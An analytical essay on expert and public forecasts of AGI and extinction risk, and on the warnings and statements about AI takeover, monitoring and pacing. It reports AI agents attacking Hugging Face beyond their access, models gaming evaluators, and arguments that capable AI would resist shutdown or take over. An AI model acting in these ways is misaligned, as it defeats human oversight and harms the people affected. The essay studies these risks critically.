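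Each respondent gives three estimates, such as the number of years until the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's estimates and averages the curves. The resulting 50% date may not match any respondent's own estimate. For example, if one respondent is certain that such machines will exist by 2040 and another is certain that they won't, the average for 2040 is 50%.

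| Survey taken | Respondents | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three rounds come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The dates for the latest round, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. The forecast date for all tasks barely moved in the six years to summer 2022, then came 13 years closer by October 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. But the later respondents expected 15 of 18 specific tasks in the 2016 survey to take longer than the 2016 group had.

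### Tasks and occupations

The 2023 respondents gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but didn't give them the same chance of being able to do every occupation until 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that is better and cheaper at every task should also be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between the two groups of respondents are unlikely to explain the gap.

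They do not know what causes the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue undisrupted. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking first about a job that is hard to automate may well lead people to give later dates. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect the world to stay normal for generations after AI becomes better than people at everything, including AI research.

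Some respondents may also have misread the question, since even professional analysts can miss one of its instructions. The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", but the survey told people to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Language models drafted most of the report, and people checked it.

Forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half the 2023 respondents stated how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and their answers put the 50% date for all tasks 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, which put the 50% date 34 years away. The same effect appeared in 2016 and 2022. The five-year change between the last two rounds is small compared with this gap, but still informative because the questions hardly changed.

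AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* advises saying that experts give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, instead of quoting a single year. These figures are much closer to what the respondents said than "2047" is.

The 2023 survey also asked about something close to superintelligence, which the questions above do not cover. Respondents estimated how likely AI was to be vastly better than people in all professions within a given time after high-level machine intelligence was achieved. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30 years. Respondents were also shown the argument for an intelligence explosion, and the median respondent gave it about an even chance of being broadly correct.

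### Answers about extinction

AI Impacts asks survey respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One variant of the question specifies that the cause is people's inability to control advanced AI, and another asks about the next hundred years. In 2023, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% on the general question, 51% on the one about control and 41% on the one with a time limit.

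Losing control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than the disaster itself. But different people answered each variant, and a difference of four points could be chance. The medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, make the difference look much bigger because people tend to answer in round numbers. The median can be 5% when slightly fewer than half of them say 10% or more, and it jumps to 10% when slightly more than half do.

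The same effect exaggerates the change in the latest survey, where the median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%. Across all three variants, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% rose only from about 47% to 51%. Opinions also vary widely. The average in the latest survey was 18%, well above the median, and 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, while nearly half gave less than 10%.

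In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

The answers are lower when the question is about extinction alone. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to make humanity extinct by 2100. According to Grace and colleagues, the median was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, who are people who were exceptionally accurate in earlier forecasting competitions. That record is a reason to take their estimates seriously, but it comes from questions that were resolved fairly soon, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

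IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) describes a study in which MIT researchers asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI. The experts judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But the study's definition of catastrophe included any loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of human extinction.

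Researchers can also take extinction seriously and worry more about other things. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question. The two results are compatible, because researchers rated a particular danger in one survey and named whatever came to mind first in the other.

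### Who answers, and when

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 responded to its survey. The response rate fell to 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round, for which AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations. If people who worry about AI are more likely to respond, the results will overstate how worried researchers are.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a fairly good reply to the concern about selection bias in the 2023 survey. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else, so committed safety researchers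 can't be the reason for that median. The people who ignored the invitation may still differ from respondents in some way that nobody measured.

An earlier survey shows how much results can depend on who is surveyed. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found a median 50% date between 2040 and 2050, much earlier than the 2061 that AI Impacts got from conference authors a few years later. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that 72 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the most cited authors in AI. People who choose to work on AGI probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. The latest AI Impacts date, 2042, falls within Müller and Bostrom's range, but that does not mean their sample was good.

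The AI Impacts survey probably has the opposite problem now. Researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the venues it samples from, so it likely misses many of the people who know unreleased models best. Those people also have more to gain from optimism about progress, so including them would not necessarily make the forecasts more accurate.

The answers are also old, since AI Impacts collected them in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. By then GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra had come out, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The survey is good evidence of what researchers thought before these events, but not of what they think now.

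### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute gets more current answers by regularly surveying a standing panel. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), its experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute chose experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so they are not a random sample of any group. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer the questions.

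The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in April and May 2026. Its article *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. A footnote sets a higher bar, instead describing a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of such tasks.

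Each panel member estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and the likely year if this happened. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

Someone who held all the median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and even odds only by the late 2050s. The summary "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the condition attached to that date.

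This is later than 2042, the date AI Impacts respondents gave for high-level machine intelligence, and the different definitions do not explain why. High-level machine intelligence also covers physical work and requires machines to do the work more cheaply than people, so it should arrive after the institute's AGI. The two surveys questioned different people and combined their answers differently, and either difference could account for a gap of this size.

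Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in October 2026. The survey used an easier definition of AGI, a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said that AGI already existed, and another 24% expected it within two years. Only 6% said the same of superintelligence, which the survey defined as far exceeding the best human experts in many fields. Even if the sample were random, the 22% figure would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

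More of these researchers, 26%, said that recursive self-improvement already existed. The survey defined it as AI that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human involvement. The 26% may have been thinking of AI that only helps with research, as METR found at Anthropic, and their answers cannot establish that the full process exists.

The institute also asked experts to predict the longest METR time horizon by the end of 2026, at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The record had doubled in less than three weeks, although the experts had expected that to take about seven months.

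This suggests that they underestimated the pace, but it is only one jump on one measure. The panel has been revising its views in the same direction. Among experts who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely rank with electricity as a "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

### Polls of the public

YouGov polled 1,770 American adults about AI for Yahoo News in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for people to control. The second result is more relevant to superintelligence, but a system can escape control without being better than people at everything.

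The 53% can't be compared directly with the 51% of AI researchers who gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. A researcher who thinks the chance is 10% would probably not call it "somewhat likely". If so, the public is considerably more pessimistic than the researchers. "Somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning, since one person may use it for a 20% chance and another for 60%.

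Polls about policy can be just as hard to interpret. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a survey from the AI Policy Institute in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. That 83% could include both people who want labels on AI-generated pictures and people who want to stop all training of larger models, so the figure is not evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

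The public seems to be more pessimistic than experts about the effects of AI, though the size of the difference varies. A 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center found that 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period in 2026, the figures were 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public. The experts' figures are nearly the same, but the public's differ by 25 points, which is too much to treat as a shift in opinion without first checking whom each organization recruited and which answers it offered.

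## Warnings by developers and public figures, and the replies

In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once a machine could think, it would probably not take long to outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. He pointed out that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In recent years, many AI developers have given similar warnings, but for different reasons, and a remedy for one danger may not address another. For example, if a company keeps a dangerous model off the market, criminals cannot use it, but the model may still do damage inside the company.

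### Nobody wrote the procedure, and nobody can read all of it

Developers cannot promise how a model will behave, because they find out what it does mainly by testing it, and they can test only some of the situations where it will be used. To know what it will do in the others, they would have to read the procedures that training has formed in its weights, which they mostly can't do for large models.

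Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, wrote in September 2026 that AI companies "can't even align or control their AIs today" and that future systems will be much harder to understand, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Aligning an AI means making its aims match what people want. Senator Bernie Sanders, whose bill would ban superintelligence, likewise said that company leaders admit they do not fully understand the technology.

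The evidence for the premises is good. Some of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained had a fault that ordinary testing would almost never reveal, and researchers can explain only a small part of what a large model does.

A fair reply is that people safely use many things whose inner workings they do not understand. Doctors used anaesthetics for generations without knowing how they worked, and employers cannot inspect a new employee's brain. In both cases, people relied on trials and supervision instead. This reply is good for a system that people use much as they tested it, but weaker for an agent that works alone for days in situations nobody foresaw.

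Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" and thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. His estimate may be optimistic, since nobody knows how long it would take to understand a large model well enough.

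### A system can satisfy its evaluator and miss the intent

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in *Science* in 1960, using the example of a military that lets a learning machine plan a war and defines victory by the rules of a war game. The machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. People have to give a machine a measurable substitute for what they want, and the machine searches for whatever scores best. A machine that searches better is more likely to find a way of scoring well that nobody intended. Wiener added that people's criticism might come too late, because machines act so much faster than people.

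This concern has more direct evidence than any of the others. Sakana AI's search loop, Chen and colleagues' research agents and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face all pursued a score in ways nobody intended. Olson (2026) reports in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most are not known to have harmed anyone.

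The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls the breaches engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat to humanity, according to the Russian news report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). He was commenting on an open letter from October 2026. Its signatories partly agree with him, since they accuse the laboratories of irresponsible negligence in ordinary security practices, according to elDiarioAR's *Más de 400 científicos denuncian la “negligencia” de los laboratorios de IA*. The same article says that OpenAI employees warned management about the dangerous behaviour of the company's agents weeks before the attack, and that management continued the experiments to avoid delaying its commercial plans. If so, a better evaluator would not have been enough, because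 the company already had the information it needed.

LeCun is right that a breached server is a long way from human extinction, but the signatories need only claim that the same failures will do more damage as models become more capable. Better engineering is an adequate reply to that claim only if it improves at least as fast as the models do.

### Improvement may outrun the checks on it

In an intelligence explosion, laws, audits and safety research would not speed up as much as AI research, so companies could be running systems that nobody had properly examined. Chan and colleagues warn that people might also have little or no oversight of the research that produced those systems.

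More than a thousand employees of AI companies made a shorter version of this argument in *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026. They see a real risk that capabilities will grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps build its successors.

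METR's later findings at Anthropic support him on the direction and, to some extent, on the cause. The review took eleven weeks, which also shows why timing matters. A company working at twice the old pace, roughly what METR found, makes 22 weeks' worth of progress in that time. At ten times the old pace, it makes more than two years' worth.

Developers already use AI for some of the checking. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta and one of Chan's co-authors, told the Wall Street Journal that people can no longer monitor AI agents without the help of AI (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대*). Automated checks could therefore speed up along with the research, but it is less clear whether they would be good enough, because a monitor can share the blind spots of the model it watches.

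Chan and 21 co-authors acknowledge that an explosion is far from certain, since bottlenecks such as limited computing power could prevent it. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds no consensus among experts on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would not help much with this danger. As CSET points out, companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them, so the loop could continue without any release.

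### People may lose control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organization that has warned about superintelligence for many years, gives the most alarming version of this argument. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes four claims about the danger and then argues that aggressive policy could still avert it:

1. AI progress will not stop at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will very likely pursue goals.
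3. They will very likely be the wrong goals.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

MIRI supports the first claim with the game of Go. Within about a year, Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest ones. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games, took three days to learn to play better than any person. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons can fire. This is good evidence that the human level is not a natural stopping point, though Go has a perfect evaluator, which many other tasks lack.

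The second claim is already partly true, because companies train agents to complete long tasks. The third depends on the two dangers described above, unreadable procedures and imperfect evaluators. Current models sometimes behave badly but usually do what people want, so "very likely" goes further than the evidence. The usual argument for the fourth claim is that a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources, and less easily if people switch it off, so a capable system would have reason to resist them whatever its goal was.

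MIRI concludes that the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like today's methods is human extinction. That conclusion can be uncertain even if each claim behind it is probable. If each of the four claims has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 41%. Nobody would board a plane with a 41% chance of crashing, so critics need to show that at least one of the claims is improbable.

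Others give numbers without such an explicit argument. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". In a related post, Evan Hubinger, a lead researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within a decade at more than 10%. Max Tegmark of MIT told CBS News that the chance of losing control in the next few decades was "way above 50%" if the race was completely unrestricted.

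In November, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said that an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip if laboratories built as fast as they could. By takeover he means AI systems, not people, deciding what happens on Earth. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) notes that this is a subjective estimate, and that in September he had put the probability of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. The two figures are compatible because the first assumes that nobody intervenes and the second covers only three years.

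Some critics think such systems are a long way off. Melanie Mitchell told CBS News that today's AI is "nowhere near" people's general capabilities, and Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expects AI to take years or decades to match them comprehensively. LeCun has long argued that language models cannot reach that level because they learn from text, have no adequate model of the physical world and plan badly. Gary Marcus thinks neural networks are unreliable when a situation differs too much from their training data. GPT-6 Astra's success in unfamiliar games counts against Marcus's view, while its poor result with the simulated robot supports LeCun's. If they are right, the danger will come later or from another kind of system. Even so, Marcus signed a 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

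In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread over decades, because organizations change slowly however good an invention is. They also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that a system needs power to do large-scale harm, and that businesses do not trust software with important decisions until it has proved itself in less important ones. In their view, audits, limited access and automatic shut-offs can restrain a system even if its goals are imperfect. These objections do not depend on the limits of language models.

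This is a good answer to scenarios in which a machine takes over the world almost immediately after becoming highly intelligent, but it has two gaps. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone giving them access. A loop of self-improvement in AI research also does not depend on decades of adoption across the economy, because it needs only one or two companies, and those companies already adopt AI fastest.

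### A few companies or states may gain great power

People could also keep full control of a superintelligence and use it to dominate everyone else. If automated research made a company's progress ten times as fast, a three-month lead over its rival would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a modest lead could become decisive, and that even the prospect of this could provoke an international conflict. A state that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to act before that happens.

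A decisive lead could also weaken the checks on power within a country. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse an order. AI that does their jobs would remove this check. Kokotajlo thinks if the companies manage to control superintelligence, the result will be "the most intense concentration of power in human history".

So far, leads in AI have been small and brief, and in November different companies were ahead on different tests. This is reassuring for now, but Chan and colleagues are concerned that once AI takes over the research, the gap might widen too quickly for rivals to keep up by copying.

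James O'Sullivan, who lectures at University College Cork, thinks talk of superintelligence is helping a few companies gain power. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), he argues that executives who warn that a machine might end humanity present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and decisions by a small group. Meanwhile, he writes, attention moves away from people whom existing systems already harm, such as warehouse workers under algorithmic surveillance.

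He has some evidence for this. Britain set up a task force on extreme future risks, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put its strictest duties on models above a threshold of training computation. But O'Sullivan also notes that Biden's order covered labour, discrimination and civil rights, so a government can address both kinds of harm. His point about light regulation applies less well in 2026, since Amodei and OpenAI have asked for binding rules, though such rules may still favour companies that can afford to comply.

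Some remedies make this danger worse. Amodei wants the leading companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, and admits that parts of this are "legally challenging" without government support. Such an agreement among rivals would look much like a cartel. It might slow an intelligence explosion but leave the same few companies in charge, which is a good reason to have outsiders write and enforce the limits.

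### People can misuse such systems

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei described how AI could enable more people to do terrible harm by supplying the skill that most who want to do it lack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports his worry about a world full of individuals with a "superintelligent genius in their pocket". A narrow AI that designs toxins would be enough to create this risk, even if it had no goals of its own.

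The evidence is strongest in cybersecurity. In a comment on *Pacing the Frontier*, Song writes that agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities in her group's tests. Critics reply that defenders can use the same agents to find the vulnerabilities first. Amodei likewise writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-directed AI systems will probably be among the best tools against badly built or malicious ones.

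Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model often cannot tell whether a request is harmful. The same polite email could be marketing or an attempt to steal a password, depending on who sends it and why. They would therefore put most of the defences elsewhere, such as in email filters. This works well for software, which people can repair in days, but less well for biology, because a laboratory may need months to develop a vaccine and nobody can patch a human body. Holding back releases, as Musk suggested, is also more useful here than against self-improvement, at least until someone publishes or steals an equally capable model.

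### What the public statements demand

Public statements about AI risk often share signatories, but their demands differ widely. The shortest, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* from May 2023, is a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers wanted to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, so they left out anything the experts might disagree on, including what to do about those risks.

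The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Opposition has also spread well beyond computer science. Trade unions, religious groups and family organizations have endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which urges keeping people in charge of AI.

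| Date | Statement | Demand | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Extinction statement of the Center for AI Safety | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Ilya Sutskever and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Prohibit development until the two conditions are met | Hinton, Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon |
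| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | US support for an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,386 employees, including Amodei, Sutskever, Shane Legg and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki |
| September 12, 2026 | First essay by Amodei | Outside evaluators inside companies; agreed limits among democracies; coordination with authoritarian states | Amodei, with public support from Sam Altman and Musk |
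| September 28, 2026 | Paper by Chan and colleagues | Mandatory reporting on automated research; ways to slow or stop it; emergency plans | 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark |
| October 2026 | Open letter on containment | Disconnect models with hacking skills from outside networks by default; an international standards body; public records of security failures | 463 experts from 34 countries, including Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell |
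| November 2026 | Second essay by Amodei | Laws on risk assessment, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing | Amodei |

The number of experts behind the October letter comes from dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. The letter's demands are the easiest to carry out, because a company can disconnect a test system without waiting for a treaty.

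News reports have overstated some of these demands. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a report from CNN's news service, says that the July signatories urged the US government to slow AI development. They asked only for help in developing the tools to do so. Their personal comments show that people with different views signed the request. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes that people must coordinate to slow the race "to survive", while Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, warns that a badly implemented scheme could make things worse.

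Amodei also disagrees with the supporters of a ban. In his second essay, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and he thinks people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei asserts that people can build AI safely but doesn't argue for it. Anthropic hopes its good practices will push rivals to do better, but by competing at the frontier it also pushes them to go faster. Mowshowitz considers even its best practices far from adequate.

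### Governments and executives against a slowdown

President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The thinking is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China gains whatever advantage AI brings. This is a serious objection to slowing down alone, and the July signatories accept it. They write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down by itself, so they want an international effort.

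The argument for racing is weaker against a joint slowdown, and it assumes that the winner would control the AI it built. If MIRI is right, the winning country would lose everything along with everyone else, so the disagreement over racing largely depends on how likely people are to keep control.

Beijing also distrusts the proposal. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei has given China some reason to suspect this. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that a slowdown does not let it overtake the United States. That condition makes the plan acceptable to him but unattractive to China, whose cooperation the third step requires.

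European officials have objected more to new rules than to the warnings. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, replied to the October letter that the EU's AI Act already gives enough protection. But the signatories want an international body, and the Act applies only in limited ways to tests conducted in California.

Some investors and executives think that slowing AI would lead to deaths it could have prevented. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023. Amodei takes it seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The amount of harm depends on the proposal. A ban with no end date might withhold AI's benefits for generations, while a one-year delay would postpone them by about a year, and the people who died in that year would miss them.

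### Clune's reasons for building self-improving AI

Jeff Clune, who co-founded Recursive Superintelligence to build self-improving systems, says he has lost sleep over the dangers. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he gives three reasons for continuing.

He first argues that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. He thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases, create abundance without further damage to the environment, and give everyone an excellent education. These benefits are a reason to want superintelligence eventually, but they do not show that anyone should build it this decade, because people could have nearly all of them later if the delay made the technology safer.

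Clune also believes that somebody will build self-improving AI whatever he does, and that it is therefore better for careful people to do the work. One researcher's absence would make little difference, but if everyone who worries about the risk reasons this way, their combined work helps make the outcome inevitable. A well-funded new company gives its competitors another reason to hurry.

His third reason is the most persuasive because researchers can test it. Methods that search without a fixed goal can find a model's weaknesses before its users do. Clune cites Rainbow Teaming, which automatically generates varied prompts to provoke bad behaviour, and a method in which models explore their own capabilities. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents also reduced bad behaviour in small models. These methods depended on an evaluator that could recognize the behaviour, so they are less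 helpful against a failure nobody has thought to test for.

### How much the testimony is worth

People inside AI companies use models months before the public does and see which experiments fail. METR found evidence of acceleration in Anthropic's internal data while analysts who had only public models were still unsure. The July signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, so their statement that companies may be close to automating AI research deserves weight. But their knowledge is of present systems. Nobody has experience of a superintelligence, and being very good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world.

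Developers also have money at stake, and a warning that a product might overpower humanity advertises how capable the product is. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing by the time Amodei's first essay appeared, and that xAI had raised $20 billion. Anthropic's shares went on sale on November 19, the same month as his second essay. Quartz read his January essay partly as a "positioning statement".

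But this interest could also discourage warnings, because investors who like a powerful product may dislike legal limits on how fast it can be developed. O'Sullivan thinks that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build AI are disguising politics as prediction. That may explain why they speak, but their arguments still need an answer, whatever their motive. Hinton and Bengio give much the same warnings, though neither runs an AI company.

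A warning is more credible when the speaker gives up or risks something by making it. Coxon left a valuable job, and Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI #195* that Coxon has pledged to donate his equity. This is strong evidence that Coxon is sincere, but only weak evidence that he is right. Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators is also more credible than an essay, because the evaluators may find things that embarrass the company.

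A long list of signatures is weak evidence of how common a view is, because it leaves out the people who disagreed and didn't sign. An earlier version of *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 names and a later one 1,386, but neither includes the number of employees who saw it and declined. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that LeCun took no part in the Chan paper, so reports that the "godfathers of AI" are worried are based on only two of the three. A survey with a known response rate is a better guide to opinion in the field, though surveys also have faults.

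The statements are not independent of one another either. Hinton and Bengio supported most of those in the table, and Clark, Pachocki and Song signed the July statement and co-wrote the September paper. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the co-authors who work at companies signed the paper in a personal capacity. In November, Hinton said it was terrifying that Christiano thought a takeover could happen within 18 months, and Hinton said he would pass this on to government leaders. If politicians then heard the warning from both men, both warnings would rest on Christiano's estimate.

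The numbers in such warnings don't come from measurements. In April 2024, Hinton said that he thought the existential threat from AI was more than 50%. That December, he put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%. The questions differ somewhat, but figures this far apart need an explanation of how they were calculated. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned on November 22 that people might lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter" than they are, but there is no unit of intelligence that would give that number a meaning. He was apparently reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's unverified claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help.

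Unlike the testimony, METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed has a stated method and a margin of error. Other people could repeat the measurement if they had the data, but the data belong to Anthropic. A panel of 40 independent experts appointed by the United Nations calls this information gap between companies and society one of the main structural problems with AI, according to elDiarioAR. Mandatory reporting and embedded evaluators, which several of the statements demand, would replace some of the testimony with measurements. CSET cautions that even good data may not settle the argument, because people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works and may interpret the same figures differently.
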